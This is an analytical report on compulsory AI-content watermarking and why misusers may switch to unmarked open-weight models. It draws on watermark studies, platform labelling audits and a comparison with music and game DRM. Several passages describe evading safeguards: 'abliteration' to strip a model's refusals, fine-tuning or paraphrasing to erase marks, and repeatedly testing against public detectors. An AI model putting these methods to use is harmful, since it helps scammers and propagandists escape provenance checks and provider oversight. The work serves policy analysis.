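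The strongest open-weight text models need far more memory than a consumer graphics card has. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, 58 times the memory of an RTX 3090. Running it would take at least ten data-centre cards of the type CAISI used for GLM-5.2. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, ten cards cost about $700 a day. A lone scammer would not pay that, but it is a minor expense for a state-backed propaganda network with hundreds of websites.

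Running an open-weight model takes less skill than it used to. Free desktop programs will download a text model and open a chat window without the user writing any code. Image tools take longer to learn, particularly if the picture must show a specific person. For celebrities, other people have often already adapted a model to do this, and Hawkins and colleagues found more than 34,000 ready-made adaptations on a single site. To depict a private individual, the user must do more work or use a website that does it for them.

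### Hosted open-weight services

Most people who want to use an open-weight model don't need to download it or run it themselves. A hosted service runs the full-size model, which customers can use from any laptop, and charges by the image or by the amount of text. Switching can even cost less than staying with their current model. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking and cost 40% less.

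The EU's marking duty applies to services that run open-weight models for customers, and complying is not technically hard. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* notes that Google has released text-watermarking code that works with the standard software for running open-weight models. A host can switch it on for every customer.

The duty is clearest for a website or an app. Many hosts also sell raw access to a model through a programming interface, for other companies to build on. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) places the duty in that case on the company that builds the app. On that reading, a misuser who calls the interface from their own short script has to add the mark themselves. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines, which recommend marking at the model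 level but don't require it. So an operator with modest programming skills may be able to rent a large, unmarked model from a law-abiding host for much less than $700 a day.

### How many generators mark their output

Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested 50 popular image generators, chosen from search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. They made at least two images with each, one of a PhD student and one a fake photograph, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They inspected the metadata, ran the C2PA verification tool and two public watermark detectors, and read any documentation and code they could find. They found machine-readable marking in 19 of the 50 generators.

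| Type of generator | Tested | Marked at least some images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own service for its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App or website that uses another company's model through an interface | 15 | 6 |
| Model or demonstration on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App or website under its own brand, model usually undisclosed | 15 | 3 |

Five of the 19 marked only some of their images. Twelve used metadata, which is easy to strip, and eight used an invisible watermark (Google's Gemini used both). The researchers also ran the five most-downloaded open-weight image models from the models' Hugging Face pages and found no detectable mark in any of the output.

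Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, the developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux, supply a free watermarking library with some of their open-weight models. Rijsbosch and colleagues detected its mark in six services whose operators did not mention it anywhere, and so may not have known about it. The mark was absent from many other services built on the same models. A default mark can therefore be lost when operators build on an open-weight model, even if nobody is trying to deceive.

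The count may be a little low, since companies can use private watermarks that public detectors cannot read. It also dates from over a year before the duty began. Since then, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta have introduced or extended marks, according to InfoQ, but they were the most likely to comply. There seems to be no later count of similar breadth, so it is unclear how many of the small apps have done the same.

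*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) and *Position* both blame providers' fear of losing users to an unmarked rival. A duty on every provider removes that risk only if authorities also enforce it on small providers. That will be difficult, because only 3 of the 40 apps and websites in the study's sample had a provider based in an EU country.

### Marks trained into the weights

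A developer who wants a mark to survive release has to put it in the weights, so that the model produces marked output however the user runs it. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMarkX*, present the most detailed recent attempt for text. It works by teaching one copy of a model to imitate another:

1. The developer keeps the original model as a teacher. A small secret network, the policy, reads the last ten words and gives every possible next word $w$ a score $M(w)$ between −1 and 1.
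2. The scores tilt the teacher's choices. If the teacher would pick $w$ with probability $P(w)$, the tilted probability is proportional to $P(w)\,e^{\delta M(w)}$, where $\delta$ sets the strength of the watermark.
3. The developer trains a second copy, the student, to reproduce the tilted probabilities by itself, and releases only the student.
4. To check a text, the developer computes the average of $M$ over the words that actually appear. Text from the student scores higher than human writing.

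Earlier researchers had tried this with a fixed rule instead of the policy, but the student learned the rule imperfectly. In one experiment by Xue and colleagues, a common measure of detection (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.99 for the teacher to 0.84 for the student. They therefore train the policy together with the student, so that the detector looks for the pattern the student actually learned. To make the mark harder to erase, they also work out which change to the weights would destroy it fastest, based on how the model would learn from text with the opposite tilt, and train the student to be insensitive to changes in that direction.

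The table gives the share of 200-token passages (about 150 words each) from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the detector caught. At the threshold used, the detector would wrongly flag about 1% of human-written text.

| What the user did to the released weights | Method of Xue and colleagues | Best earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 92% | 84% |
| Compressed them to 4 bits per parameter | 79–91% | 81–83% |
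| Deleted half of them | 84–89% | 78–80% |
| Averaged them equally with the unmarked original | 28% | 14% |
| Trained them further on maths problems, 300 steps | 43% | 22% |
| Trained them further on maths problems, 1,500 steps | 17% | 8% |

The mark reduces quality only slightly. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for another model to predict (lower is more fluent), rose from 3.6 to 4.2, compared with 4.9 or more with the earlier methods. Accuracy on four reasoning tests dropped by at most 0.43 percentage points. Accuracy fell more, by 8.4%, when the model worked as an agent, using tools over several steps.

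Someone who downloads such a model and uses it as is would produce marked text most of the time. The mark would also survive compression, which home users need to fit a model on their hardware. For a new model, averaging with the unmarked original is a smaller threat than the table suggests, because the developer never releases that original. For models already released, though, the unmarked weights are on thousands of hard drives, and a marked update would not stop people from using them.

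The mark's main weakness is further training, which any user can do. In the experiments, the mark faded as a side effect of training the model on maths data unrelated to watermarks. Misusers already retrain models for other reasons, such as to depict a particular woman or to remove refusals, and might lose the mark without trying. The experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.

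Image models can also be modified to mark their output. In a demonstration by Xue and colleagues, a detector caught 90% of the images from one model that builds a picture piece by piece, and the marking made a standard quality score 4.6% worse. Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, end with a decoder that turns the model's internal representation into pixels. A method called Stable Signature retrains this decoder so that every image carries the mark. But the decoder is a separate part, and a user could replace it with an unmarked one from an earlier release.

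### Whether a model inherits the mark from its training data

Developers often train new models on the output of stronger ones, so an open-weight model might pick up a closed model's mark by accident. Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, tested this for images by training a second model on a first model's watermarked pictures. The mark disappeared with the usual kind of diffusion model, which works on a compressed version of the picture. Compression erased some watermarks, and adding and removing noise during training destroyed others. Marks did carry over between diffusion models that work directly on pixels, but those models make small, poor images. Marks also carried over between models that generate an image piece by piece, using a watermark that Meintz and colleagues designed for the purpose.

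Meintz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a language model fine-tuned on watermarked text left traces of the watermark in its own writing. Given a large sample of that writing, the owner of the watermark's key can use these traces to tell where the training data came from. This is much easier than labelling one email. A watermark is also harder to learn the more preceding words it depends on. When Xue and colleagues had a student model imitate a fixed rule based on two preceding words, detection came out at 0.54, barely better than guessing. The watermarks on commercial models also depend on several preceding words, so an open-weight model trained on Claude's or Gemini's answers probably produces text that their detectors would pass as unmarked.

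### What else goes when a misuser switches

The developer of a closed service trains the model to refuse harmful requests and runs separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters. CAISI points out that users who host a model themselves can also bypass the refusals, for example by "abliteration", an edit to the weights that removes the tendency to refuse. Even without such changes, refusals vary. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did.

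A misuser who runs an open-weight model also needs no account with a closed provider, which could ban them, keep logs for the police and compare their requests with other customers'. OpenAI's action against more than 40 networks and Anthropic's account of the romance-scam bot both depended on seeing the requests. When the operator runs the model, investigators have only the finished content, as Recorded Future did with CopyCop. X cut Grok's output of sexualised images within days by changing a setting, but no developer can later restrict a model that runs on somebody else's computer. If a misuser uses a hosted open-weight service instead, the host could keep records and refuse requests, but may not want to.

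Open weights also have benefits. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. This supports releasing the weights, but providers still lose sight of scams and propaganda when the people behind them leave their services.

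For fraud and propaganda, the provider's view of how people use its model may matter more than the mark. Providers were catching operations from their logs years before marking became compulsory. Anthropic limits its text detector to selected organisations, so a romance scammer's victim cannot check for a text watermark. A scammer who switches to a model on a home computer because of the mark avoids a check the victim could not have made, and also escapes the one company able to see the same script going out to hundreds of other people.

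## How often a mark survives and gets read

A mark exposes a misuser only if it survives until someone checks for it and that person has a detector that can read it. The less often both happen, the less reason a misuser has to switch to an unmarked model.

### From the image generator to the viewer

A fake news photograph made with ChatGPT carries two marks, because OpenAI has adopted both Content Credentials, which are signed metadata, and Google's invisible SynthID watermark, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union. If someone posts a screenshot instead of the file, the metadata is lost before the picture reaches a social network.

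Uploading a file often destroys any metadata it still has. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with one video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The reporters confirmed that the file had Content Credentials, then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed them. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", which did not mention AI and appeared in a description they had to click to open. One video is too few to give a reliable labelling rate.

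A platform can still read the record when a file is uploaded and attach its own label before deleting the record. Indicator tested this in autumn 2025 with 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 items from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools. IPTC, the news industry's body for metadata standards, worked out which companies' marks the platforms had recognised.

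| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Whose content it recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's, not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Some of Google's or OpenAI's, none of Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

LinkedIn missed Meta's output because Meta recorded the AI origin in an older kind of metadata, which LinkedIn did not read. Pinterest missed Google's because Google and OpenAI used different versions of Content Credentials, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. The fake photograph from ChatGPT would therefore have been labelled on LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube, but probably not on Instagram, which did not read Content Credentials.

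Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. Both audits predate the marking duty, and the second used only tools from three large companies, so the rate for all AI content was probably lower. Instagram has since made creators more responsible for labeling their own AI images and videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*), but people who intend to deceive will not do so voluntarily.

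Watermarks survive uploads better than metadata does, but ordinary handling can still damage them. Reuters generated 40 images with Meta's Muse Image, and Meta's public detector recognised all 40. After the reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size, the detector missed 55%, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI detector can't catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal. EBU Spotlight found that Google's detector failed on a photo of a screen showing a Google-generated image. Both cases involve fairly drastic changes, so they are weak evidence about the mild compression that most uploads involve.

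### From the chatbot to the reader

If a fraudster writes a letter with Claude, pasting it into an email does not affect the watermark, but the letter's length affects how likely a detector is to find it. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text, the method on which Claude's watermark is based. They generated answers to 500 questions with each of two open-weight models and set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. The detector caught 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400 tokens. On computer code it did barely better than guessing. Xue and colleagues' watermark did far better at 200 tokens, but it biases the model's word choices, which SynthID-Text does not do in the setting Nemecek and colleagues tested.

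The real rate for Claude or Gemini could be higher or lower, because Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest available detector and no provider has published its settings. Detectors also missed many marks in unedited text in other tests. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), 24 of a small sample of 30 unedited SynthID texts scored in the range where the detector would return "uncertain".

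Changing a few words does little to weaken detection. *ByteMark* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted 15% of the words at random or inserted 15% extra tokens. Detection of SynthID-Text stayed above 0.95 on the 0.5-to-1 scale that Xue and colleagues used. Nemecek and colleagues got only 0.78–0.82 on unedited text, so the type of text and the watermark's settings seem to matter more than light editing. Even a score of 0.95 does not guarantee that the detector catches most passages when false alarms have to be rare.

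In the forensic-readiness study, a second model paraphrased the 59 SynthID texts that the detector had caught, and 58 lost their mark. Translation by another tool also removes the mark, because none of the original word choices remain. Anthropic says a translation by Claude carries a new mark, even if a person wrote the original. Many people reword or translate AI drafts without trying to hide anything, so a good deal of marked text probably loses its mark this way.

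Weak detection is less of a problem for estimating how much marked text a site contains than for judging a single text. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, compare watermarks to wastewater testing, which tracks a disease across a town without diagnosing anyone. If a website had 10,000 reviews, 1,000 of them from marked models, a detector that catches 57% of marked text and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 570 marked reviews and 90 others. About one flag in seven would be wrong, so the site could not fairly punish an individual reviewer. But anyone who knew both rates could estimate from the 660 flags that about 1,000 reviews were marked. That estimate leaves out text from unmarked models, so it would fall whether spammers gave up or switched to those models.

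### Who can check

Several large providers now offer free public tools for checking images, audio or video. EBU Spotlight's summer 2026 guide lists the main ones, and Anthropic has a similar tool for files.

| Provider | What anyone can check | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Images, audio and video, by asking its Gemini chatbot | Weaker after heavy compression or editing |
| OpenAI | Images and audio | No video |
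| Meta | Images, audio and video | Missed 55% of the cropped images in the Reuters test |
| TikTok | Images and video made with its parent company's tools | Still a preview |
| Anthropic | Files with Content Credentials | Text detector open only to selected organisations |

None of these public tools checks text. OpenAI announced in an October update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was extending its marks to text in the EU. Someone who answers a voice-scam call has no file to upload. Even a recording may not help, since OpenAI warns that its check can miss short or heavily altered clips.

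Smaller providers are further behind. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies large enough to fall under California's act. Seven appeared to have none, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator. By Indicator's count, 82 of the roughly 190 signatories to the EU's Code of Practice signed its provider section and so promised to build a detector.

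Each tool recognises only its own company's content, and a viewer who finds a suspicious picture doesn't know which company to try. Many people will ask a chatbot instead. The Decoder reports a test of chatbots on Sora videos that still had their visible watermark. Gemini recognised all of them as AI-made, while ChatGPT missed 7.5% and Grok 30%.

The Code tries to fix the fragmentation. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out the options:

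- a standard public interface that sends a query to the right detector;
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that names the detector to use;
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories;
- another solution that works about as well.

If this succeeds, people could check a picture against many providers' watermarks with one upload. That would make marks more useful to victims and journalists, but it would also give misusers a stronger reason to avoid marks. Displacement measured in the first months of marking may therefore be smaller than the displacement that occurs once checking is easy.

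Detectors that need no mark would reduce the advantage of switching to unmarked open-weight models, because they look for stylistic or statistical traces of AI and so can flag those models' output too. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) found that these detectors did better on short passages, while watermark detectors did better when someone had altered individual words. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Code makes the use of mark-free detectors optional because they are not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements.

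### Removal as an alternative to switching

Misusers can also remove marks on purpose, often with little effort. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, more than 10,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked a tool that claimed to remove Claude's watermark, according to Nemecek and colleagues. Nobody had published evidence that it worked.

A scammer can respond to a mark by switching to an open-weight model, removing the mark, or leaving it in place. Suppose a fake image earns the scammer $100, and there is a 10% chance that the mark survives and somebody reads it in time to ruin the scam. The mark costs the scammer $10 per image on average, so switching makes sense only if it costs less than that, counting the extra work and any loss of quality. If removing the mark costs $1, the scammer will do that instead, unless switching costs even less. Even $1 may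 not be worth spending when the mark is unlikely to be read, as on a platform that labels 14% of AI images or in a letter whose recipient cannot check text for a mark.

Making a mark harder to remove would therefore catch more of the misusers who stay with closed models, but it would also push more of the others towards unmarked ones. A closed provider can still observe misusers who remove its marks, but not those who switch to an unmarked model.

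### How labels affect trust in unlabelled content

Partial labelling can also make unlabelled content look more trustworthy. Psychologists first found this with warnings on fake news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed Americans true and false headlines and asked which they would share. In a group that saw no warnings, participants were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. In a second group, where most false headlines carried a warning, participants were willing to share 16.1% of the headlines with a warning, but 36.2% of the false ones without it. Some apparently assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check.

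On those figures, warnings reduce total sharing of false headlines only if more than about 32% of those headlines carry one. If 14% do, which was Instagram's labelling rate in March 2026, sharing would rise from 29.8% to 33.4%. That is probably too pessimistic, because people who rarely see a warning have less reason to read anything into its absence. "AI-generated" is also a milder label than "false". Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, found that it lowered belief in a headline by about a third as much as "false" did.

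The closest test of AI labels is *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, who surveyed over 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. Participants judged claims paired with either a real photograph or an AI-generated image. Labelling an AI image made false claims less credible, as intended, but also made true claims less credible. Participants also found false claims with real, unlabelled photographs more convincing when AI images were labelled.

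An unlabelled fake from an open-weight model would probably benefit in the same way, since viewers can't tell it from a photograph. This increases the incentive to switch to such a model and, equally, the incentive to remove marks. Both incentives grow as platforms get better at labelling marked content and viewers learn to rely on the labels. In the fake-news experiment, the effect disappeared when researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because participants no longer took a missing warning as approval. The equivalent for images would be signed metadata from cameras, which would mark genuine photographs.

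## Copy protection on music and games: its effect on buyers and pirates

Compulsory marking is only a few months old, but record companies and game publishers have long sold restricted products while unrestricted copies circulated for free. Their technical locks, which limit copying or use, are known as digital rights management (DRM). Opponents of DRM argue, much as critics of marking do, that honest customers put up with the restriction and everyone else finds a version without it. Economists have been able to check that argument against sales of music and games.

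### One unprotected copy can supply everyone

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002) sets out the best-known form of the argument. Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers wrote it, speaking for themselves and not the company. They start from three assumptions: some buyers of any mass-market product will be able to copy it, people copy things when this is possible and interesting, and fast connections link the people who copy. They call the resulting sharing, from swapped discs to Napster, the "darknet", a use of the word unrelated to today's dark-web forums.

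On these assumptions, a lock has to hold against every buyer, because the first person to break it can pass an unlocked copy to all the rest. Biddle and colleagues also call a lock weak if one person's method opens it on every device, a weakness they describe as "break once, break everywhere". The lock on DVDs had this weakness. Code for opening it spread across websites and newsgroups and even appeared on T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such code.

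Biddle and colleagues argued that a shop selling a locked song competes with free copies that have no lock, so the lock makes the paid version worse. They concluded that a vendor would probably earn more by selling unprotected files and competing on convenience and price. They pointed to software companies that made customers plug a physical key into the computer and lost sales to rivals that did not.

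"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" (2002) argues that copy protection can sometimes work. If people share only within small, isolated groups, even weak protection works well, because each group needs its own member who can break it. If everyone can search everyone else's files and copy them instantly, even the best protection achieves nothing. Real sharing falls somewhere in between. In 2002, for example, films were so large that only determined or very price-sensitive people downloaded them when a rental cost a few dollars.

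The argument included no sales data, and one of its own examples complicates it. DVDs sold extremely well despite their lock. DivX, a rival rental disc that stopped playing after two days unless the customer paid again, failed. Hardly anyone who played a DVD noticed the lock, so sellers may lose money because of inconvenience that buyers notice, rather than because of the lock itself.

### Music after EMI dropped DRM

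Songs bought from Apple's iTunes store in its early years would play on any iPod in the household but were harder to move between computers, and songs from one company's store often would not play on another company's device. In April 2007 EMI, one of the four major record companies, announced that it would sell its whole catalogue without copy protection (DRM). Sony, Universal and Warner did not fully follow until April 2009, so for two years similar albums were on sale with and without DRM.

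Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used this gap to estimate how DRM affected sales. She drew artists at random from the four companies' lists and collected monthly American sales for 5,864 albums by 634 of them, all released before EMI's decision. She compared the change in EMI's digital sales with the change at the other three companies over the same months. For example, if EMI's sales had risen 30% and the others' 18%, she would have estimated that dropping DRM raised sales by about 10% (1.30 / 1.18 ≈ 1.10).

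Her equation has this form, leaving out some controls:

$\log(S_{it}+1) = \beta\,(\mathrm{EMI}_i \times \mathrm{After}_t) + \delta_i + \mu_t + \varepsilon_{it}$

Here $S_{it}$ is the digital sales of album $i$ in month $t$. The term $\delta_i$ controls for anything constant about an album, such as its genre, and $\mu_t$ controls for anything that affects all albums in a given month, such as the growth of iTunes. The remaining variation is $\varepsilon_{it}$. The effect of dropping DRM is $\beta$, which converts to a percentage as $e^{\beta}-1$.

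| Albums | Change in digital sales after EMI dropped DRM |
| --- | --- |
| All | +10% |
| Sold over 1 million copies in first three years | No significant change (between about −32% and +23%) |
| Sold under 100,000 | +24% |
| Sold under 25,000 | +30% |
| Sold under 25,000 and released before 1992 | +41% |
| Jazz and classical, all sales levels | +28% |
| Hip hop and R&B, all sales levels | No significant change |

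The overall figure ranged from 8% to 13%, depending on which controls Zhang included and whether she matched each EMI album with similar ones from other labels. Barney Wragg, EMI's former head of digital operations, told her that the company had seen a rise of about 10%. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, as later published in *Management Science*, also gives 10%.

Zhang's estimate could be biased in either direction. Apple sold EMI's unlocked tracks in better sound quality than the locked ones, which may account for part of the rise. But the other three companies put some of their music on Amazon without DRM in the autumn of 2007, so her comparison group was partly unlocked, which would make her figure too low. Her result for hits is uncertain, because a range from −32% to +23% is compatible with DRM having either protected or reduced sales of the biggest sellers.

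Zhang thinks obscure albums gained because sharing helps people discover them. A listener whose friend passes on a song by an unfamiliar artist may go on to buy something else by that artist, whereas everyone has already heard the hits on the radio. To test this, she looked at EMI artists, such as Al Green, who had also recorded for other companies. Their albums for those companies still had DRM, so they were no more useful to buyers than before, yet sales of the obscure ones also rose, by a smaller amount. This is good evidence for discovery, but it means much of the gain came from people hearing new music, not from pirates deciding to pay. Zhang did not measure piracy, and she notes that it may have grown by more than sales did.

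### Whether removing DRM turns pirates into buyers

Sinha, Machado and Sellman (2010), in *Don't think twice, it's all right*, studied pirates more directly through surveys and experiments with consumers. They concluded that removing DRM could turn some pirates into paying customers and make people willing to pay more for legal music. They also found that producers could gain by lowering their prices. However, these results rely on what people said they would do, and answering honestly may have meant admitting to an offence. Zhang's sales data are consistent with the findings for obscure albums, but don't confirm them for popular ones, which pirates copy most.

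*Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management* (Vernik, Purohit and Desai, 2011) models consumers' choice between a CD, a legal download and a pirated copy. In the model, removing DRM can reduce piracy even though it makes copying easier. An unlocked download is a closer substitute for a CD, so the download store and the CD shop have to cut prices to compete, and some pirates then buy a legal copy instead.

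An example with invented numbers shows both effects at work:

1. A listener values an unlocked album at \$12 and a locked one at \$9. The bother and risk of pirating it are worth \$7 to her, so a pirated copy leaves her \$5 better off.
2. The store sells locked albums at \$8. Buying leaves her \$1 better off, so she pirates.
3. The store removes the lock and still charges \$8. Buying now leaves her \$4 better off, so she still pirates.
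4. Competition brings the price down to \$6. Buying leaves her \$6 better off, so she buys.

The store now earns \$6 a copy instead of \$8, so it needs a third more customers to earn the same amount. This is why Vernik and colleagues find that less piracy does not guarantee more profit. They also find that copyright owners do not always gain from making illegal copying harder. They show what can happen under certain conditions, but do not measure how often those conditions held.

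### Games in the first weeks after release

PC games are a better test of whether copy protection can work at all. Denuvo is software that publishers build into a game to stop people tampering with its copy protection. *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in 2024 by the economist William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina, covers 86 Denuvo games released on the Steam store between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Hackers broke the protection on some of these games within days and on others after months.

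Volckmann compared games that hackers had cracked early with games of the same age that were still uncracked. For this comparison to work, the timing of cracks had to be more or less random, because hackers might otherwise target games that sell well first. He found that neither price nor user ratings explained which games were cracked sooner, according to heise online's *Games*. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so he relied on Steam reviews and player counts, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

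| When the crack appeared | Total revenue lost |
| --- | --- |
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero |

These figures are from WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). The loss declines steeply because games earn most of their revenue soon after release. KitGuru puts the loss at about 19% of revenue for each week after a crack exists, so the total loss depends on how much revenue is still to come. If a crack after six weeks costs 5% of total revenue, roughly a quarter of that revenue must still have been to come, since 19% of a quarter is about 5%. Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for longer than three months, and Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that a publisher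 who removes it after week 12 loses almost nothing on average.

The main limitation is that all 86 games had Denuvo, so the study shows what a publisher loses when the protection is cracked but not how many customers avoided a game because of it. The study also leaves out the fee publishers pay for Denuvo. Review and player counts are imperfect substitutes for sales. The publishers who paid for Denuvo presumably expected piracy to hurt them, so the 20% probably overstates what an average PC game would lose.

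Publishers seem to have reached a similar view of how long protection is worth paying for. McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, explains that Denuvo charges a subscription, so keeping it longer costs more, and that publishers often quietly remove it a couple of months after launch.

Many buyers complain that Denuvo slows their games down, though the evidence on this is disputed. Zike Cao of the Rotterdam School of Management found that games with Denuvo get significantly lower user ratings on the review site Metacritic. The title of his paper, *Revenge after 'Freebies' Are Gone?*, suggests that some of the low scores come from people angry at losing a free copy, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to harm to paying customers.

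### The protected weeks in 2026

Volckmann's data stop in 2022, and Denuvo has since become much less secure. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) describes a general bypass that appeared at the end of 2025. It installs a driver at the deepest level of the operating system, which intercepts Denuvo's security checks and returns the results needed to pass them. According to McNally, this made big new games available to pirates on the day of release if they turned off Windows security features, a risk that only some of them took.

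Conventional cracks, which remove the protection from the game, have also become faster. A hacker known as voices38 took about a month to crack Capcom's *Pragmata*, and hackers cracked six Denuvo games over two days in early September, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026). By Volckmann's figures, a crack after a month costs a publisher between 5% and 20% of a game's revenue.

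Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 in California in mid-September over 26 games, without knowing their identity. A separate cracking group, DenuvOwO, announced that it was stopping (Sobiraj, 2026, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*), but voices38 wrote on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal". By the end of November, Denuvo's requests for information had not revealed voices38's name, and the company was planning to try cryptocurrency services and internet providers (Sobiraj, 2026, *Denuvo versus voices38*). The lawsuit seems to have scared off one supplier of cracks, but pirates need only one supplier to continue.

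### Why DRM helped games and hurt music

Dropping DRM raised music sales, but having it cracked early cut game revenue by a fifth. The difference is probably whether an unlocked copy already existed. Anyone with a computer could turn a CD into files, so locking downloads did not stop pirates and inconvenienced only paying customers. A new game usually has no unlocked copy until somebody cracks it, and until then a pirate has to buy it, wait or do without.

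Both results fit the argument of Biddle and colleagues, with one addition. A lock is useful until the first open copy appears and of very little use afterwards, but for games most of the revenue can come before then. Even a broken lock burdens buyers until the publisher removes it, so keeping Denuvo on a cracked game makes little sense.

None of this means that most pirates would pay if they couldn't get a free copy. Suppose a game that would sell a million copies uncracked loses 200,000 of those sales to an early crack, and five million people download the crack. Then only 4% of the downloaders would otherwise have paid. The five million is invented, but for any heavily pirated game, the number of illegal downloads greatly overstates how many buyers the crack drew away. Likewise, the number of scams written with open-weight models greatly overstates how many scammers switched to those models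 because of marking requirements.

The studies of music and games also infer people's movement between sources from sales alone, whereas some research on closed piracy sites follows individuals from one source to another.

### How far the comparison with AI marks holds

DRM restricts what people can do with a product they have paid for, whereas a mark only shows where content came from and leaves it fully usable. Someone who makes a birthday card with a closed image model can still print it, edit it and send it to anyone. Zhang's 10% is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary users marks would drive away, although marks may have other drawbacks for them. An imperceptible watermark is closer to the lock on DVDs, which most people never noticed, than to the lock on iTunes songs.

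Misusers also often have much less incentive to look for an unmarked model than pirates have to look for a free game. A pirate who finds a cracked game saves the full price every time, while a misuser who avoids a mark saves only what the mark would have cost them. That was \$10 in the earlier example of the scam image, and it is nothing where nobody can check for the mark.

Removing a watermark also has a narrower effect than breaking copy protection. Once a hacker cracks a film, everyone who wants it can watch the same unlocked copy, but a scammer has to strip the watermark from each fake photograph separately. A tool that reliably removed one provider's watermark could still spread, and would be a "break once, break everywhere" problem. The rush to bookmark a supposed remover for Claude's watermark suggests that there would be demand for such a tool.

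Biddle and colleagues discussed watermarks themselves, in a form that now looks unfamiliar. In 2002 some companies and politicians wanted players and computers to search for a watermark in music and films and refuse to play a file without the right licence. The paper predicted that this would fail, for four reasons:

- a device that refuses files is worth less to its buyer than one that does not;
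- simple editing can strip the watermark or make it unreadable;
- every device needs a secret key to read the watermark, and somebody will extract it;
- hardware stays in people's homes for years, so manufacturers cannot replace a broken detector quickly.

AI providers largely avoid the last two problems because they run their detectors on their own servers, where the key stays secret and updates take effect immediately. The first problem does not apply to a rule that only requires disclosure of origin. The second remains. Meta's detector, for example, missed some cropped images.

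The paper also points out that a public detector lets anyone check whether a mark has been removed. The new rules make this problem worse. The EU's Code and California's law call for free image detectors, which let a misuser crop or compress a fake and retest it until the detector finds nothing. Anthropic's restricted text detector does not give scammers this feedback.

Biddle and colleagues thought that a different kind of mark, which they call a fingerprint, was more practical. The seller puts a pattern in each copy that identifies its buyer, so if the copy turns up on a file-sharing network, the police know where it came from. Nobody outside the company can be sure of having removed the pattern. Biddle and colleagues expected people to feel uneasy about sharing a file that might identify them, but doubted that there would be a reasonable legal response if everyone shared anyway. The unique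 identifier that California requires could work like a fingerprint if a provider can connect it to an account. Misusers would then have a reason to switch to an unmarked model even if victims never check for marks, because the provider's records could identify them.

### Open-weight models as the unprotected copy

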